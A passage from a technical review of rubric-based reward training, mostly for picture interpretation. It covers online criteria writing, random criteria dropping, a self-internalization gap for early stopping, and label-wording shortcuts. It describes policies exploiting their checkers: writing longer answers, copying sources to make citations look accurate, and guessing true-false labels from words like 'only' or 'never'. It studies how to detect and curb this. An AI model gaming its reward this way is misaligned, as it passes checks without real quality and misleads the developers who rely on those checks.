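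Vetoes and exact tests by a program leave the checker less to decide. Yu and colleagues also found that it helped to hide the stored answer from the model that extracts a value. Showing the model that answer raised undeserved passes from 11.5% to 15.7% on responses with no final answer. However, few propositions about a picture's meaning have an exact value to extract.

### Penalising errors and revising the list

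A list that mostly rewards inclusion needs more items that penalise errors. These are harder to write, because a writer can list what an answer should contain but can't foresee every way it might go wrong. A general item such as "makes no false claim about the picture" would require the checker to see the picture and examine every claim in the answer, as the claim-precision rewards for captions do. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training, but the policy's behaviour may change later. Some projects therefore write new items during training, based on the policy's current behaviour.

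*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers that meet it both get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds that the product dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

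The method compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier one, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini turns the differences within each of eight pairs of answers into new criteria. It then removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria, which are added to the human-written list before the policy's next update.

They justify this with a limit on how far an incomplete list can distort an update. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the update under the complete list and $g_{\text{list}}$ the update under the actual one, then

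$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{list}}\| \le C \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|,$$

where $C$ depends on the policy but not on the list. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. But the formula assumes that the verdicts are correct, and an invented criterion that doesn't belong in the complete list would add an error of its own.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general requests and tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answer to a standard one. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

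| Reward | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall score, no list | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written list | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written list plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written list plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written list plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
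| Human-written list plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

New criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%, but correcting for length reduces this gain from 8.6 points to 2.4. The correction also removes the entire gain over the untrained model from the fixed human-written list. This fits the finding that lists of desirable content teach a policy to write more. After the correction, the fixed general requirements did about as well as the new criteria from the previous step, so a few permanent items may provide much of the benefit with far less work.

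The policy scored 63.2 with new criteria and 61.0 without them on the human-written criteria for held-out requests. These results show better final answers, but they do not directly show that the policy exploited its checker less, because Rezaei and colleagues did not track a training judge and a stronger judge side by side.

Shao and colleagues revise their lists in a similar way. At each step, a model reads all the rollouts for a question and writes new items that either reward useful information missing from the list or penalise bad behaviour. For example, if the policy copies passages word for word from its sources, which makes its citations look accurate, a new item can penalise this. A program then removes items on which every rollout gets the same score and keeps those on which the scores vary most. Without the new items, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap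 widened as training continued.

Keeping the most variable items could cause problems for interpretations, because rollouts may vary most on whether they mention the colour of the folders, or on whether they see an exhausted worker or a company in decline. New items could also reward a rival reading that the reference left out, which might be an improvement. But a model would then determine what counts as a good interpretation, and the reward would depend less on what people had written or approved.

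Yang and colleagues vary which criteria count instead of writing new ones. At each step, they drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn reward. They drop the same criteria for all the rollouts in a group to keep their rewards comparable. Criteria that overlap weaken this effect. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, "the plant is wilted" and "the plant's leaves droop" are both removed only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which worked better.

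With half the criteria removed, the largest policy averaged 57.4 on ResearchQA over the last 200 steps, compared with 50.4 with all of them. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts, it averaged 30.1 and 28.2, respectively. Removing criteria made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. Stopping training near step 200 would have helped more, since the policy trained with all the criteria had reached 67.5 on ResearchQA by then.

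### Knowing when to stop

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs to know when real quality peaks, but the training reward doesn't show this. Regular grading by a panel of strong models would show it, but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

The policy first writes answers with the list of criteria in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with the list and without it:

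$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and list})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the list as it would with it.

In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak checkers, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical checker, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training reward's peak. These differences are small. The gap would be more useful in a run like the one on ResearchQA,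 where the score fell by more than 20 points, but Yang and colleagues did not use it.

Developers can't use the gap to detect that the list is incomplete, because the gap measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that list. With the strong medical checker, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but when the judges had no list, that run's final answers lost to the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. Developers would still need some judgements made without the propositions, preferably by people.

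### Shortcuts in labelling

Labelling statements true or false avoids the checker's errors, because the policy can't gain an undeserved pass through its choice of words. But a lucky guess still earns the full reward, and the policy may be able to infer the label from a statement's wording without looking at the picture.

Suppose half the statements are false, and "only" or "never" appears in 30% of the false ones but only 5% of the true ones. A policy that answers "false" whenever a statement contains either word, and "true" otherwise, is right 62.5% of the time. This strategy is weak by itself, but it improves the guesses of a policy that can already answer most of the statements correctly without guessing.

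MetaphorStar's 7B model probably classified about 88% of statements correctly before training. If it could reliably classify 76% of them and its answers to the rest were random, this cue would raise its accuracy to 91%. On a test that requires correct answers to all ten statements about a picture, its score would rise from 28% to 39% without any improvement in how well it interprets pictures.

Testing on new pictures doesn't protect against cues in the true-false statements if the same model wrote the training and test statements, as GPT-4.1 did for MetaphorStar. A different kind of test, such as multiple choice, is more informative. The cues are unlikely to explain the 7B model's large gain on multiple choice. But they could explain why the full training set raised its true-false score further and left its multiple-choice score unchanged. Growing familiarity with true-false questions could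 also explain this.

Testing a model on the statements without the pictures would detect strong cues in the wording. With 492 statements, half of them true, pure guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95 of 100 tests, so a score of 62.5% would be unlikely to come from guessing. But a model can also recognise some true statements because they are plausible. "The wilted plant in the office implies a stressful working environment" sounds true to someone who has never seen the picture. One could separate plausibility from wording by comparing an untrained model with one trained only on the labelled statements, again without pictures. Most of the difference between their scores would come from patterns in how the statements were written.

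Another useful test is to give the trained policy the wrong picture. If it still marks "The plant on the desk is wilted" as true when the picture shows a healthy plant, it is not relying on the picture.

The same idea can remove the cues from the training data if a writer uses each sentence with two pictures, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. A policy that ignores the pictures can then be right only half the time, because the wording no longer predicts the label. Such pairs are easy to make for visible facts and fairly easy for tone, but much harder for symbols. "The wilted plant represents an office worker," for example, would need a second picture in which a wilted plant clearly stands for something else.
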